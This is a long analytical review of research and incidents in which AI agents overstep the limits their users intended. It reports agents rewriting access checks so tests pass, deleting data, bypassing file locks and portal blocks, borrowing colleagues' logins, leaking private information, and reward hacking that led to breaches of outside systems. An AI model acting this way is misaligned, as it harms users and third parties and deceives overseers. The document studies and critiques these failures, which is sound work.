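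This check is sensible, but it filtered out nothing. The researchers rejected five of 505 candidates, all of them duplicates. The check can also show only that the traps respond to caution as the researchers imagined it, not that the boundaries are in the right place.

Some violations look like good work. In one scenario, the user asked Claude Code to fix a test that was failing with an "unauthorized" error. Claude Code rewrote the faulty access check so that it let everyone in, left a comment where the real check should go, and reported that the test now passed.

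### What happens when the prompt stops listing the limits

A prompt that spells out what the agent may touch is easy to score, but then the agent no longer has to infer anything. To measure the difference, Qu and colleagues made 76 pairs of prompts that were identical except for a paragraph stating the scope of the user's consent. They ran both versions in Claude Code with three models:

| Model | Over-eager with the statement | Over-eager without it |
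|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The rise from 0.0% to 17.1% represents 13 of 76 scenarios, which is large for such a small change in wording, and the rates for the other two models also rose. But the effect was much smaller in the full benchmark of 500 scenarios, where GLM-4.6 overreached in 14.4% of scenarios with no stated limits and 11.8% of those with explicit ones, a gap that could easily be chance. The researchers picked the 76 pairs by hand and treat the bigger figure as an upper bound. The small experiment's results also varied between versions. Without the statement, MiniMax-M2.7 overreached in 21.1% of scenarios in one version and 6.6% in another. Stating the limits probably helps, but a 17-point improvement is unlikely.

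### Harness or model?

The full benchmark took about 7,500 runs, with four harnesses and six models in 15 combinations. Across all of them, agents overreached in 10.8% of runs. Three models ran in every harness:

| Harness | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Codex CLI (OpenAI) | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
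| OpenHands (open source) | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

Moving Sonnet 4.6 from OpenHands to Claude Code raised its rate by 26.6 points, while the largest gap between models within any one harness was 15.9 points. In Gemini CLI, the three models hardly differed.

Qu and colleagues call the first three harnesses permissive and attribute OpenHands' low rates to its asking before it continues. This explanation is doubtful because they switched off confirmation prompts for the tests, including in OpenHands, so that the agents could run unattended. OpenHands also completed 74.8% of its tasks, slightly more than the others, so it wasn't simply doing less. Something about the harness evidently mattered, but the experiment doesn't show what it was.

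*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by largely the same team, reversed the ranking. It tested the same four harnesses with five models and found over-eager behaviour in 19.5% of 10,000 runs. OpenHands now had the highest rate, at 36.2%, against 11.2% to 16.1% for the others. Its rate with Sonnet 4.6 rose from 1.1% in the earlier study to 42.8%.

Much of this is due to the new scoring rule, which also counts any run that leaves the folder with a file added or missing, whether or not the user would mind. The researchers deliberately applied pressure too, with lines about an imminent demo, notes supposedly forwarded from a senior executive, and bait files. They devoted part of their budget to the kinds of scenario that had already provoked violations. One of the added lines invites the agent to clean up anything else it likes, which arguably authorises some of the actions that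 the traps count as violations. The 19.5% therefore measures how often the team could provoke overreach, as they acknowledge, and is weak evidence of how often it happens unprovoked.

The original 27.7% for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 may also be unreliable. The published totals for that pairing include 14 critical violations, but its pass rate implies about 44 runs with at least one. In the follow-up, the same pairing scored 19.6% despite the added pressure.

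In both experiments, the harness accounted for more of the variation than the model did. But their results conflict on which harness is safe, so a company choosing a coding tool can't rely on either ranking.

### Vague instructions on shared systems

The tidy-up request is clear about the job and silent about its limits. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, made the job itself vague. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 families of tasks from the running of software and servers, such as deleting old branches of code, restarting a service or silencing an alert. They modelled each family on a documented incident, security flaw or feature of a real tool. Within a family, the files and the correct action stay fixed, and only the instruction changes, in three respects:

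- **The action.** Four levels run from a full statement of what to do to a vague hint.
- **The target.** Four levels run from a unique name to a phrase such as "the old one", which fits several objects.
- **The stakes.** The instruction places the work either on a contained system or on a shared one, where a mistake would spread and be hard to undo.

Each task had 32 versions, for a total of 2,208 prompts. The agents ran without asking for confirmation, in sealed containers with both real and imitation tools.

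The scoring separates two kinds of violation. An agent that deletes a neighbouring branch in place of the one the user meant has hit the *wrong target*. An agent that uses a broader or more destructive command than the job needs has shown *excessive scope*, even if it picked the right branch. These are the rates over all runs:

| Harness and model | Did exactly the right thing | Wrong target | Excessive scope | Either violation | Asked the user |
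|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 15.8% | 26.0% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 20.3% | 31.0% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 31.8% | 44.4% | 46.3% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 13.1% | 24.9% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 24.3% | 31.4% | 32.6% | 31.8% |

The two kinds of violation, wrong target and excessive scope, mostly occur together. DeepSeek-v4's figures imply that about 30% of its runs showed both, so nearly every run with a wrong target also counted as excessive scope. This is partly because touching an object with a different owner can count as both.

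Ji and colleagues' headline figure is that agents broke a boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. Over all runs, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%. The choice of rate matters when comparing agents. DeepSeek-v4 had the highest violation rate over all runs because it acted in 83% of them, but it had the lowest rate among runs in which the agent acted. The overall rate matters more to an operator who leaves an agent unattended.

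Vague targets did the most harm. When the instruction fully named the target, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted were exactly right, compared with only 8.6% at the vaguest level. The test's design explains part of this drop, because at the vaguest level several objects fit the description and only one counts as correct, so a guess will usually fail. The agents could have chosen not to guess, but they still acted in 36% to 81% of runs at that level, depending on the agent. Most of these errors resemble the PocketOS agent's wrong guess more than over-eagerness. The better evidence of over-eagerness is that even when the target was fully named, 31.4% of the runs in which the agent acted went beyond the necessary scope.

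Information about the consequences made almost no difference. Agents acted in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared ones, and refusals rose from 0.5% to 1.0%. The quality of the actions didn't change. The prompts only indicated that the stakes were high and didn't tell agents to be careful, so the result doesn't show that agents ignore explicit warnings. But a careful human administrator would slow down after learning that a command would affect the live system.

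The kind of system mattered far more. Excessive scope occurred in 14.4% of runs on tasks such as managing project issues, 59.8% on deployment and traffic control, and 77.2% on infrastructure. In the last two areas, a single setting often controls many services, so a clumsy fix for one service affects the others.

### Sharing more than the task needs

An agent can also overreach without deleting or breaking anything. For example, it might tell a shop what is in a user's email when the user only gave it permission to read the email.

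*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents leak private information, using 246 tasks on working copies of a discussion forum, an online shop and GitLab, a site where programmers review each other's code. Each task came with a chat, an email thread or notes that mixed what the agent needed with private facts it didn't. In one task, an agent asked to approve a piece of code did so, but mentioned in its comment that a colleague would soon be away. Leak rates ranged from 12% to 46%, depending on the model. Leaks were most common in tasks that called for long pieces of writing. At least one model leaked something in 89 of the 96 tasks that involved a forum post, compared with 1 of the 26 that involved adding a product to a wish list.

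The researchers also asked the models whether it would be acceptable to share each private fact, and concluded that such questions make models look more careful than they are. The published comparison appears to use task-completion scores where it should use privacy scores. With the privacy scores given elsewhere in the paper, the conclusion holds for GPT-4o mini and for GPT-4o, which answered well 92% of the time and acted well 64% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo did about equally well on both, and the two Llama models did better when acting than when answering. All these models are now old, so their leak rates are mainly of historical interest, but the mismatch is still a good reason to test what an agent does instead of relying on its answers.

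Agents can reveal information about a user through their clicks and browsing as well as the text they type. *SPILLage* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) tested shopping agents on the live Amazon and eBay sites, with 180 tasks and 1,080 runs. Suppose a user with diabetes wants cheap glucose test strips, and their messages also mention a divorce. The agent might include the divorce in a search. It might also browse products for single mothers, which could let the shop infer something sensitive even if the agent never typed anything about the divorce. The researchers counted about five times as many disclosures through clicks and browsing as through typed text.

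That ratio is hard to interpret. It counts events, and an agent may click and scroll more often than it types. The language model that counted the events was also given the user's whole request, a list of the irrelevant facts and the agent's next goal. A real shop sees only the clicks, so it might not make the same connection. The researchers, some of whom work for the browser company Brave, are right that a filter on typed text would miss this channel, but their count doesn't establish how much a shop would learn.

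The problem persists in newer agents. *Capable but Careless* (2026) tested fifteen agents that operate ordinary applications, using a mock workspace of six apps. Twelve leaked information in more than half of the scenarios, and several of the best at completing tasks were among those that leaked most often. The researchers made the scenarios harder than everyday requests and advise readers to use the rates only to compare agents.

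*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a less controlled study, gives a few examples from agents with real email accounts. Over two weeks, twenty researchers interacted with six agents that had persistent memory and access to a chat server. Most of the disclosures of private information followed deliberate manipulation, so they belong with attacks. One agent refused to hand over a social security number but later forwarded the whole email containing it to a stranger who had made up a story.

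In two other cases, agents leaked information under less pressure. One agent, Doug, declined to arrange a meeting between its owner and someone it treated as untrustworthy, but revealed the owner's private email address in doing so. Another, Ash, had told a visitor it would keep a secret. When its owner asked for a public summary of the previous day, Ash posted a long account that disclosed the secret's existence, though not its content. These cases show that agents with ordinary access can leak information by accident, but Shapira and colleagues didn't set out to measure how often.

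### Staged files and real work

Nearly all of these tests use invented files. A folder of five files, one of which holds the only copy of the passwords, is not typical of a real computer, and an agent that recognises a test may behave differently from how it would in real use.

Lim and Neo instead started with 100 real coding sessions from a public collection. They cut each one off partway and had a second model continue it by playing the user and inventing the results of the agent's commands. The second model steered each run towards one of three situations. They tested three agents, for a total of 900 runs.

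In the first situation, the agent's login fails while a colleague's login details are in a nearby file. Agents used the colleague's details in 1% to 6% of runs, although in some runs they never found those details. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro published a proposed change under a colleague's name. When the simulated user objected and asked whether to handle it themselves, the agent used the colleague's account again to withdraw the change.

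In the second, the file the agent needs to edit is locked. Agents got around the lock in 87% to 94% of runs. In the third, the user only asks questions, such as why a program is slow. Kimi K3 edited files anyway in 31% of runs and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15%.

The rates range from 1% to 94%, so an average rate of over-eagerness depends mostly on which situations the tester includes. Across all three situations, a judge model gave the agents average severity scores between 1.4 and 1.5 out of 10, where 1 is the lowest score, and about 70% of runs scored 1.

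Another judge compared some of the continued sessions with genuine ones and picked the more realistic of the two. It chose the continuation 42% of the time, compared with 43% for the real sessions on which the continuations were based and 29% for scenarios written from scratch. None of the 900 runs contained an explicit statement that the agent was being tested. This is a clear improvement on staged folders, although the comparison rests on only ten sessions and everything after the cut is still invented.

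### Who decides what the user allowed?

Both Qu and colleagues and Ji and colleagues fix the agent's limits in advance. This makes the results repeatable, but it also means that runs are judged by the researchers' own view of where those limits belong. Two people reviewed 50 OverEager-Gen runs. One labelled 15 of them over-eager and the other labelled 19, while the automatic rules had flagged 25. The combined human verdict was that six of those 25 were false alarms. If the same share held for all the recorded violations, about a quarter of them would be actions that a reasonable person might defend.

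The reviewers agreed with each other fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73. (Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement that chance alone would produce.) But they could see the automatic verdict before giving their own, which may have pulled them towards it and towards each other. UnderSpecBench has a higher kappa, 0.86, for judging whether an agent that took no action had asked, refused or put the task off. That figure doesn't measure whether people would draw the boundaries in the same places.

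Lim and Neo used a language model as the judge, with a narrow written rule for each situation, and one person reviewed ten runs of each kind without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge and the reviewer agreed on every clear case involving borrowed logins and locked files. On the sessions with only questions, they agreed in seven cases out of ten, a kappa of 0.44. In all three disagreements, the agent had changed only comments or documentation, which the reviewer didn't consider a real edit. Lim and Neo attribute this to the reviewer misreading the rule, which forbids any edit. That is correct for scoring, but the reviewer's reaction is also evidence of what a user would mind. Lim and Neo estimate that the reviewer would have upheld only 55% of the judge's positive verdicts on these sessions, which would reduce Kimi K3's rate from 31% to roughly 17% if the share were the same for every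 model.

The locked files raise a similar doubt, since an agent might mistake a lock for a fault it should repair. Lim and Neo tested this by repeating the runs with a project rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never got round the lock under this rule, so their earlier behaviour may well have been a misunderstanding. Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13 of 100 runs. In one, it unlocked the file by reflex, reread the rule and left the file alone. In another, it acknowledged that the rule was a hard constraint, concluded that it needed "to work around it", and tried several tricks to do so.

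## Incidents with deployed agents and what counts of them show

Outside the laboratory, nobody sets an agent's limits in advance or checks every file it touches. An incident becomes public only if someone notices the damage, works out what the agent did and decides to tell people. Public accounts therefore come from users, developers and victims, who rarely write up the tasks that went well. These accounts can still establish whether agents overreach on real systems, including systems that belong to other people, which staged tests can't do.

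### A place in a gym class

Andrew Bird, head of AI at an Australian firm, wanted an agent to book gym classes that filled up quickly. He used OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model operate other software, with Anthropic's Claude as the model. According to The Indian Express (2026), the agent found that the gym's booking system had weak access controls and would accept bookings well outside the normal window. Later, Bird was fourth on a waiting list and asked the agent whether he could move up. The agent tested whether it could cancel another member's reservation and removed the person at the top of the list. Bird told it to reverse this, but it couldn't.

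The harm was small, though it affected a stranger. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) also reports that the removal secured Bird a place, but removing one person from the front of the queue would only have moved him from fourth to third.

The agent treated Bird's question as an order. Some of the agents that Lim and Neo tested made the same mistake by editing files when a user only wanted to know why a program was slow. Bird also had no right to remove another gym member, and so could not have authorised the agent to do it. The gym's poor security made the removal possible, but a human assistant who found the same flaw would probably have mentioned it and left the list alone. Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD (2026), treated the case as an example of goal misalignment, in which an agent achieves the task in a way the user didn't approve.

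### A false tip to the police

In autumn 2026 Anthropic found in its test records that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, describes the case in an article carried by PhillyVoice. Anthropic had told the model to invent sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved killing and had a form for tips. The model submitted the form anonymously, claiming it had seen someone matching the suspect's description near the scene, although the page described no suspect. The tip was marked as spam and never reached a detective.

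The instructions told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they did not forbid submitting a form. Lior argues that the model treated anything not on the list as allowed, and recommends also telling agents what they may do. That is plausible, but a made-up witness statement in a murder case could reasonably count as destructive, so the model may also have misapplied the rule against destructive submissions.

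Anthropic blames this and several similar incidents on persistence, meaning that a model that can't finish a task as instructed finds a workaround when it should stop and ask. That explanation fits another case, in which a research model was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form and went to the real website when the copy failed to load. It doesn't fit the police tip, because nothing had blocked the model. The model did what Anthropic had asked, which was to make up a task on a live page and do it, so much of the fault lies in that request.

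### Deleted databases and home folders

The most publicized deletions happened to people using ordinary commercial products. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He reported that the agent had deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, after he had told it to change nothing. The agent also incorrectly wrote that the data could not be restored. Replit then separated its customers' test databases from their live ones.

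That December, a Claude Code user reported on Reddit that the agent had deleted most of the files on his Mac after he asked it to clean up an old project. Its command listed several folders to delete, ending with the shorthand for his home folder.

The two cases have different causes. Replit's agent broke an explicit instruction and was clearly over-eager, like the one at PocketOS. The loss of the home folder seems to have come from a mistake in writing a command, more like the case with the Windows junctions. But in all four cases, the agent could run a destructive command on live data without anyone confirming it, so a company can guard against such losses without first settling the cause.

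### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what it did from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The agent didn't have the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

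The agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. In a statement quoted in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the company said its models had been trying to look up answers and "took actions we did not intend".

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the portal had blocked the agent and the agent had found a way around the blocks. This case is clearer than the gym booking because, although the research request didn't specify which systems the agent could enter, the blocks gave the agent information about what it was allowed to do.

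The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. He also described the agent's activity on three other Australian websites, including the institute's, as "entirely normal" because it had accessed only public information there. The documents released in November suggest this description was too favorable, since the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from the institute.

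### What OpenAI found after the Hugging Face breach

The breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was much more serious. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full abilities. The tests were supposed to run without internet access, but agents reached the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks, and compromised parts of its systems between 11 and 13 July. They downloaded four private collections of code. In its technical report, OpenAI describes this as reward hacking because the agents went looking for the answers to a test meant to measure whether a model could work out an attack for itself.

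ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's internal tests. The agents had begun leaving each other messages, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

Some imbalance is inevitable, because an agent that has solved its task has no reason to ask for help. An unsolved task is also not necessarily impossible, although ExploitGym had warned that some of its tasks might be. Still, the ratio is large, and it is consistent with the ImpossibleBench experiments, in which GPT-5 cheated far less once it could end an impossible task by asking for a human.

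The agents also rarely gave up. OpenAI found that those allowed to reason for longer were more likely to probe their surroundings and join the discussion. Longer runs give agents more chances to do anything, so this finding doesn't show that they become more willing to break rules as their honest attempts fail. Either way, an agent left working overnight is more likely to do these things than one given a short run.

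#### Shortcuts that training had rewarded

OpenAI then searched the training records of the models involved and found that they had already earned rewards for similar conduct. In one training task, an agent had to recreate software that it could query but not see. It gained access to the original and copied it into its answer, and the scoring program rewarded it.

In another, the agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site with a particular "updated" time. The site had no way to set this time. The agent took administrator control of the computer, changed the time, and again received a reward.

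OpenAI saw shortcuts take hold in its own models during training. Cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the incident, and so did out-of-bounds probing in a run that OpenAI examined for it. Most of the cheating consisted of finding answers on public websites or in a project's code history. OpenAI says that it tries to repair faulty tasks but can't ensure that every problem is solvable as intended. It also says that users often want clever shortcuts, which makes it hard to draw the boundary between those and cheating.

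OpenAI did not retrain the model without the faulty tasks, so its records alone can't prove that those rewards caused the breach. Anthropic ran a more direct test, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It trained a model further on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations based partly on the Hugging Face breach, this model attacked outside systems to complete its task. The model did not misbehave to the same degree before the extra training.

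The result agrees with Anthropic's 2025 experiment on learned cheating. Exposure to flawed environments was again artificially high, since the researchers had picked only those, but such environments are common. During a month-long freeze in April 2026, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its production training environments for problems that included reward hacking and broken tasks.

The breach is weaker evidence about the products people use. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, ChatGPT's normal harness and standing instructions could make models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. OpenAI was measuring its own product, but the result is consistent with the large effects that harnesses and wording had in independent tests.

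### Anthropic changes its explanation

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In its first account, Anthropic said that Claude had come across real systems and treated them as part of the exercise. The company considered the cases closer to operational failures than to model failures.

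In September, Anthropic revised its explanation of the incidents. Its first explanation had relied on the models' written reasoning, which kept referring to the internet as a simulation. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude wrote. It attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way allows it to continue, and to recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when that could do harm.

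The case that most worries Anthropic involves Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package. Anthropic's researchers restarted the model from various points in the record and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but acted in much the same way, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

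They also showed individual pieces of the same evidence to fresh copies of the model, without the rest of the record. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. So the model could read the evidence correctly, but did worse when a correct reading would have meant stopping.

The other cases differ more than the general diagnosis suggests. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was a permitted target because it had the same name as the fictional one. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An unreleased research model stopped as soon as it realised that its target was real, but usually continued when Anthropic reran the episode.

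A fourth incident, from January 2026, became known only in August. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally disabled the machine it was supposed to attack. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the model tried to abandon the exercise, but a flaw in the test prevented this. It then entered a third party's system, which it took to be part of the exercise, and read one person's private information. Much of the blame lies with the faulty test.

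The set-up contributed to all four incidents. None of the prompts defined which systems were in scope, and Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been properly cut off from the internet. But the set-up can't explain why models given the same opportunity behaved so differently. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

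Anthropic found no single cause in the models' training. METR, whose tests of cheating are described earlier, has agreed to investigate independently. This is important because the published analysis is Anthropic's assessment of its own models.

### Two attempts to count

In mid-2026, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 cases in which an agent had clearly acted against the user's intention. METR found 18 in its own tests of what models can do. Another 24 came from public documents, and companies shared two anonymously. METR believes most of the 24 public cases occurred in real use. The list excludes cases from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

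A language model then graded each case on how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task and how much it concealed. In 25 of the 44, the agent did some of both. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look, but METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every one.

The total depends heavily on what people chose to publish. Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's own reports on three of its models and the other three from a single OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may account for most of the list only because it wrote the most about its models, so the counts don't show that its models were the worst. METR also selected its own 18 cases as the most interesting of more than 100 solutions it had judged to be cheating.

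The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a research organisation in London, searched much more broadly. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for posts that mentioned AI, used words suggesting deception or alarm, and included either a picture or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model discarded clearly irrelevant posts. A stronger one read the rest, including any screenshots, and scored each from 0 to 9 for evidence of scheming or related behaviour. The researchers kept posts that scored at least 5 and merged reports of the same event.

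| Stage, October 2025 to March 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Posts left after the first screening | 183,420 |
| Posts scoring 5 or more | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |

"Scheming" is a strong word for most of the 698 incidents. The researchers define scheming as covert, but they also count related behaviour, so an agent that openly ignores an instruction can qualify. Of the incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, which means the evidence was clear but partial, minor or of doubtful credibility. Only one scored 8, and none scored 9.

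In the incident that scored 8, an agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains the library, rejected the change, and the agent then published a blog post shaming him. The agent's owner later released the instructions he had given it, which did not call for anything like this.

To check the scoring, two people rated 52 posts. They agreed fairly well with each other (weighted kappa 0.70), and the model agreed slightly better with their combined verdict (0.77). But 52 posts are too few to measure a small error rate. If the model wrongly scored just 0.2% of the 183,420 posts at 5 or more, it would produce about 370 false alarms, two-fifths of the 895.

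Neither catalogue is designed to count over-eager actions. METR's includes only cases in which an agent acted deliberately, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues told their model to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. The deleted home folder would probably not qualify for either catalogue, although its owner lost more than most of the people whose cases did.

### Why the rise is hard to interpret

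Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 65 incidents in the first month of their study and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. The number of posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, so more talk about misbehaving AI doesn't explain the increase.

However, the number of posts is a poor substitute for the number of tasks people give to agents, which nobody outside the AI companies knows for either month. If the number of tasks grew fivefold over the same months, incidents would have increased about as much without any change in how agents behave. A shift from chatbots to agents would also produce more serious incidents, because a chatbot that only writes text can't delete a database. It would produce more screenshots of commands too, which make convincing evidence.

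The Centre has continued the count as the Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) reports more than 300 cases in July, almost twice as many as in June. The earlier study had found 319 in the month to 12 March. If the method has stayed the same, the July increase returned the count to about its earlier level after an unusually low June.

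Duplicate reports add a smaller uncertainty to the count. Part of the researchers' method for merging differently worded reports works only within 60 days, so an old story that becomes popular again could be counted twice. This could happen with Bird's gym booking, which he described months before newspapers reported it in August. The method can also merge two separate incidents by mistake. Adding different catalogues together would cause more double counting, since they often draw on the same company reports.

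#### What goes unreported

Most incidents are probably never catalogued. The Observatory finds one only if a user notices it and posts about it on X with a picture or a link. Eastern Eye notes that most of this year's cases came from software developers. If a pensioner's agent cancels the wrong appointment, the incident is unlikely to be recorded.

Lists that depend on news coverage miss even more incidents. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) counts 109 new entries in the AI Incident Database between February and April 2026. Those entries cover every kind of harm involving AI, and some describe older events.

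Companies can miss incidents in their own records. OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of test and training runs. It emailed the Australian agency responsible on 10 September, 12 weeks after the breach. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff first read it the next day. The government's own systems had not detected the breach.

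In the Hugging Face case, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's staff to unusual activity in a test on 27 June, and they decided the test didn't need to stop. The company has since acknowledged that some early signs could have led to a faster response. It also argues, in a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, that the field has no clear standard for reporting misalignment.

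#### From a count to a rate

Published incident counts don't show how often agent tasks go wrong, which is what a user wants to know when deciding whether to trust an agent with a folder. Suppose people gave agents 10 million tasks in July, one in 1,000 went wrong, and users posted 3% of the failures. The Observatory would find 300 incidents. It would also find 300 if people had given agents 100 million tasks, one in 100,000 had gone wrong, and users had posted 30% of the failures. The failure rate in the first hypothetical case is 100 times the rate in the second.

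Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts from its tests, training and other internal records, and found only the four incidents it already knew about. Having a total makes it possible to calculate a rate, but that rate is of little use for estimating how often agents with internet access cause such incidents. In the first scan, 98% of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so most of the models could not have broken into anyone's system. Anthropic also searched only for incidents of similar or greater severity.

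The closest thing to an incident rate comes from recorded coding sessions. Transluce searched 8,600 sessions, some from a public collection and some from internal use. In the public collection, agents seriously overstated their success in 1.8% of sessions and seriously weakened a check on their work without permission in 1.9%. An agent does the latter when, for example, it adds its changes to a project's main code without the user's approval.

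These percentages are more informative than a count of complaints because the researchers examined whole sessions, including uneventful ones. But the sessions came only from programmers who agreed to share their work, and a language model made the judgements. The percentages also cover only two kinds of misconduct, so they don't measure how often an agent deletes a file that its user wanted. Because a session can contain many tasks, 2% of sessions could be a much smaller share of tasks.

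### Is this "rogue AI"?

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the news agency Anadolu that people shouldn't treat every such incident as evidence of "rogue AI". He agrees that the agents pursued their objectives in ways their operators did not intend, but he thinks this is far from the science-fiction scenario in which AI quickly becomes too intelligent for humans to control. He also distrusts the companies' accounts, because impressive stories about their systems attract investment and may help them shape regulation.

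Bruce Schneier, a security expert who lectures at the Harvard Kennedy School, thinks there have been too many incidents to dismiss as publicity. He told Anadolu that some people had suspected the Hugging Face breach was a marketing gimmick, but that similar behaviour then appeared elsewhere, including in the AI Security Institute's tests. He compares agents to a genie who grants a wish exactly as worded, and calls the gym booking "a perfect example". He doesn't think the agents are malicious.

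The two therefore disagree more about how much the agents' actions matter than about what the agents did. Schneier has the stronger argument about publicity. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. A company that wanted attention for the Medicare breach is unlikely to have sent the news to a public inbox three months late.

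Schneier's remark that "it's happening everywhere" is harder to support. All four of Anthropic's incidents took place in tests built by one firm, Irregular, which was also running the test in which a similar case disclosed by Meta in August occurred. These five cases are evidence that models from different companies will attack real systems when a faulty test lets them, but they are not five independent signs of a problem in everyday use. The gym booking and the Replit deletion are stronger evidence of such a problem because they began with ordinary work on software that anyone could use.

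## What has been tried to make systems respect unstated limits, and how well it works

Several things might have stopped the agent that removed a stranger from Andrew Bird's gym class. Training could have made it reluctant to touch other people's bookings. It could have asked Bird whether he meant his question as an order, or its harness could have blocked any cancellation he hadn't approved. Researchers have tried all three approaches. The oldest remedies change the agent's objective and date from when the usual test subject was a simulated robot on a small grid.

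### Charging for changes

Amodei and colleagues suggested in 2016 that a designer who can't list everything a robot should leave undisturbed, such as a vase in its path, could penalize it for any change to its surroundings. Under this *impact penalty*, the robot would still act but would prefer routes that disturb less. The designer must also choose a baseline, the state of the world against which changes are measured. The obvious baseline is the starting state, but a robot penalized for every difference from it will also resist changes that people make.

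Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave the idea a precise form. At each step, the system receives

r − β · d(s; s′)

where r is the reward for the task, s is the current state, s′ is the baseline state, d measures the difference between them, and β sets the weight of the penalty. A robot that crosses a room gains very little by walking through a vase, so a modest penalty deters it. A robot that makes an omelette earns enough to outweigh the penalty for breaking eggs.

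Their measure of difference, *relative reachability*, is the average loss of options:

d(s; s′) = (1/N) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over all N possible states x. In the simplest version, R(s; x) is 1 if the system can get from s to x and 0 if it can't.

Suppose a room contains two vases and nothing else matters. It has four possible states: both vases intact, only the first, only the second, or neither. A robot that does nothing can still reach all four. If it breaks the first vase, it can no longer reach the two states in which that vase is intact, so the penalty is 0.5. If it breaks both, it loses three states and the penalty is 0.75. An older measure depended only on whether the robot could return to the baseline, in which both vases are intact. It gave the maximum penalty of 1 in both cases, so once the robot had broken one vase, breaking the other added no penalty.

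The choice of baseline, the state against which a robot's effects are measured, matters just as much. Krakovna and colleagues showed this in small simulated worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so a robot penalized for such changes from the starting state takes the dish off the belt before the customer can eat it.

Comparing the outcome with a world in which the robot never acted fixes this but creates another problem. In the second test, the robot earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. The robot therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

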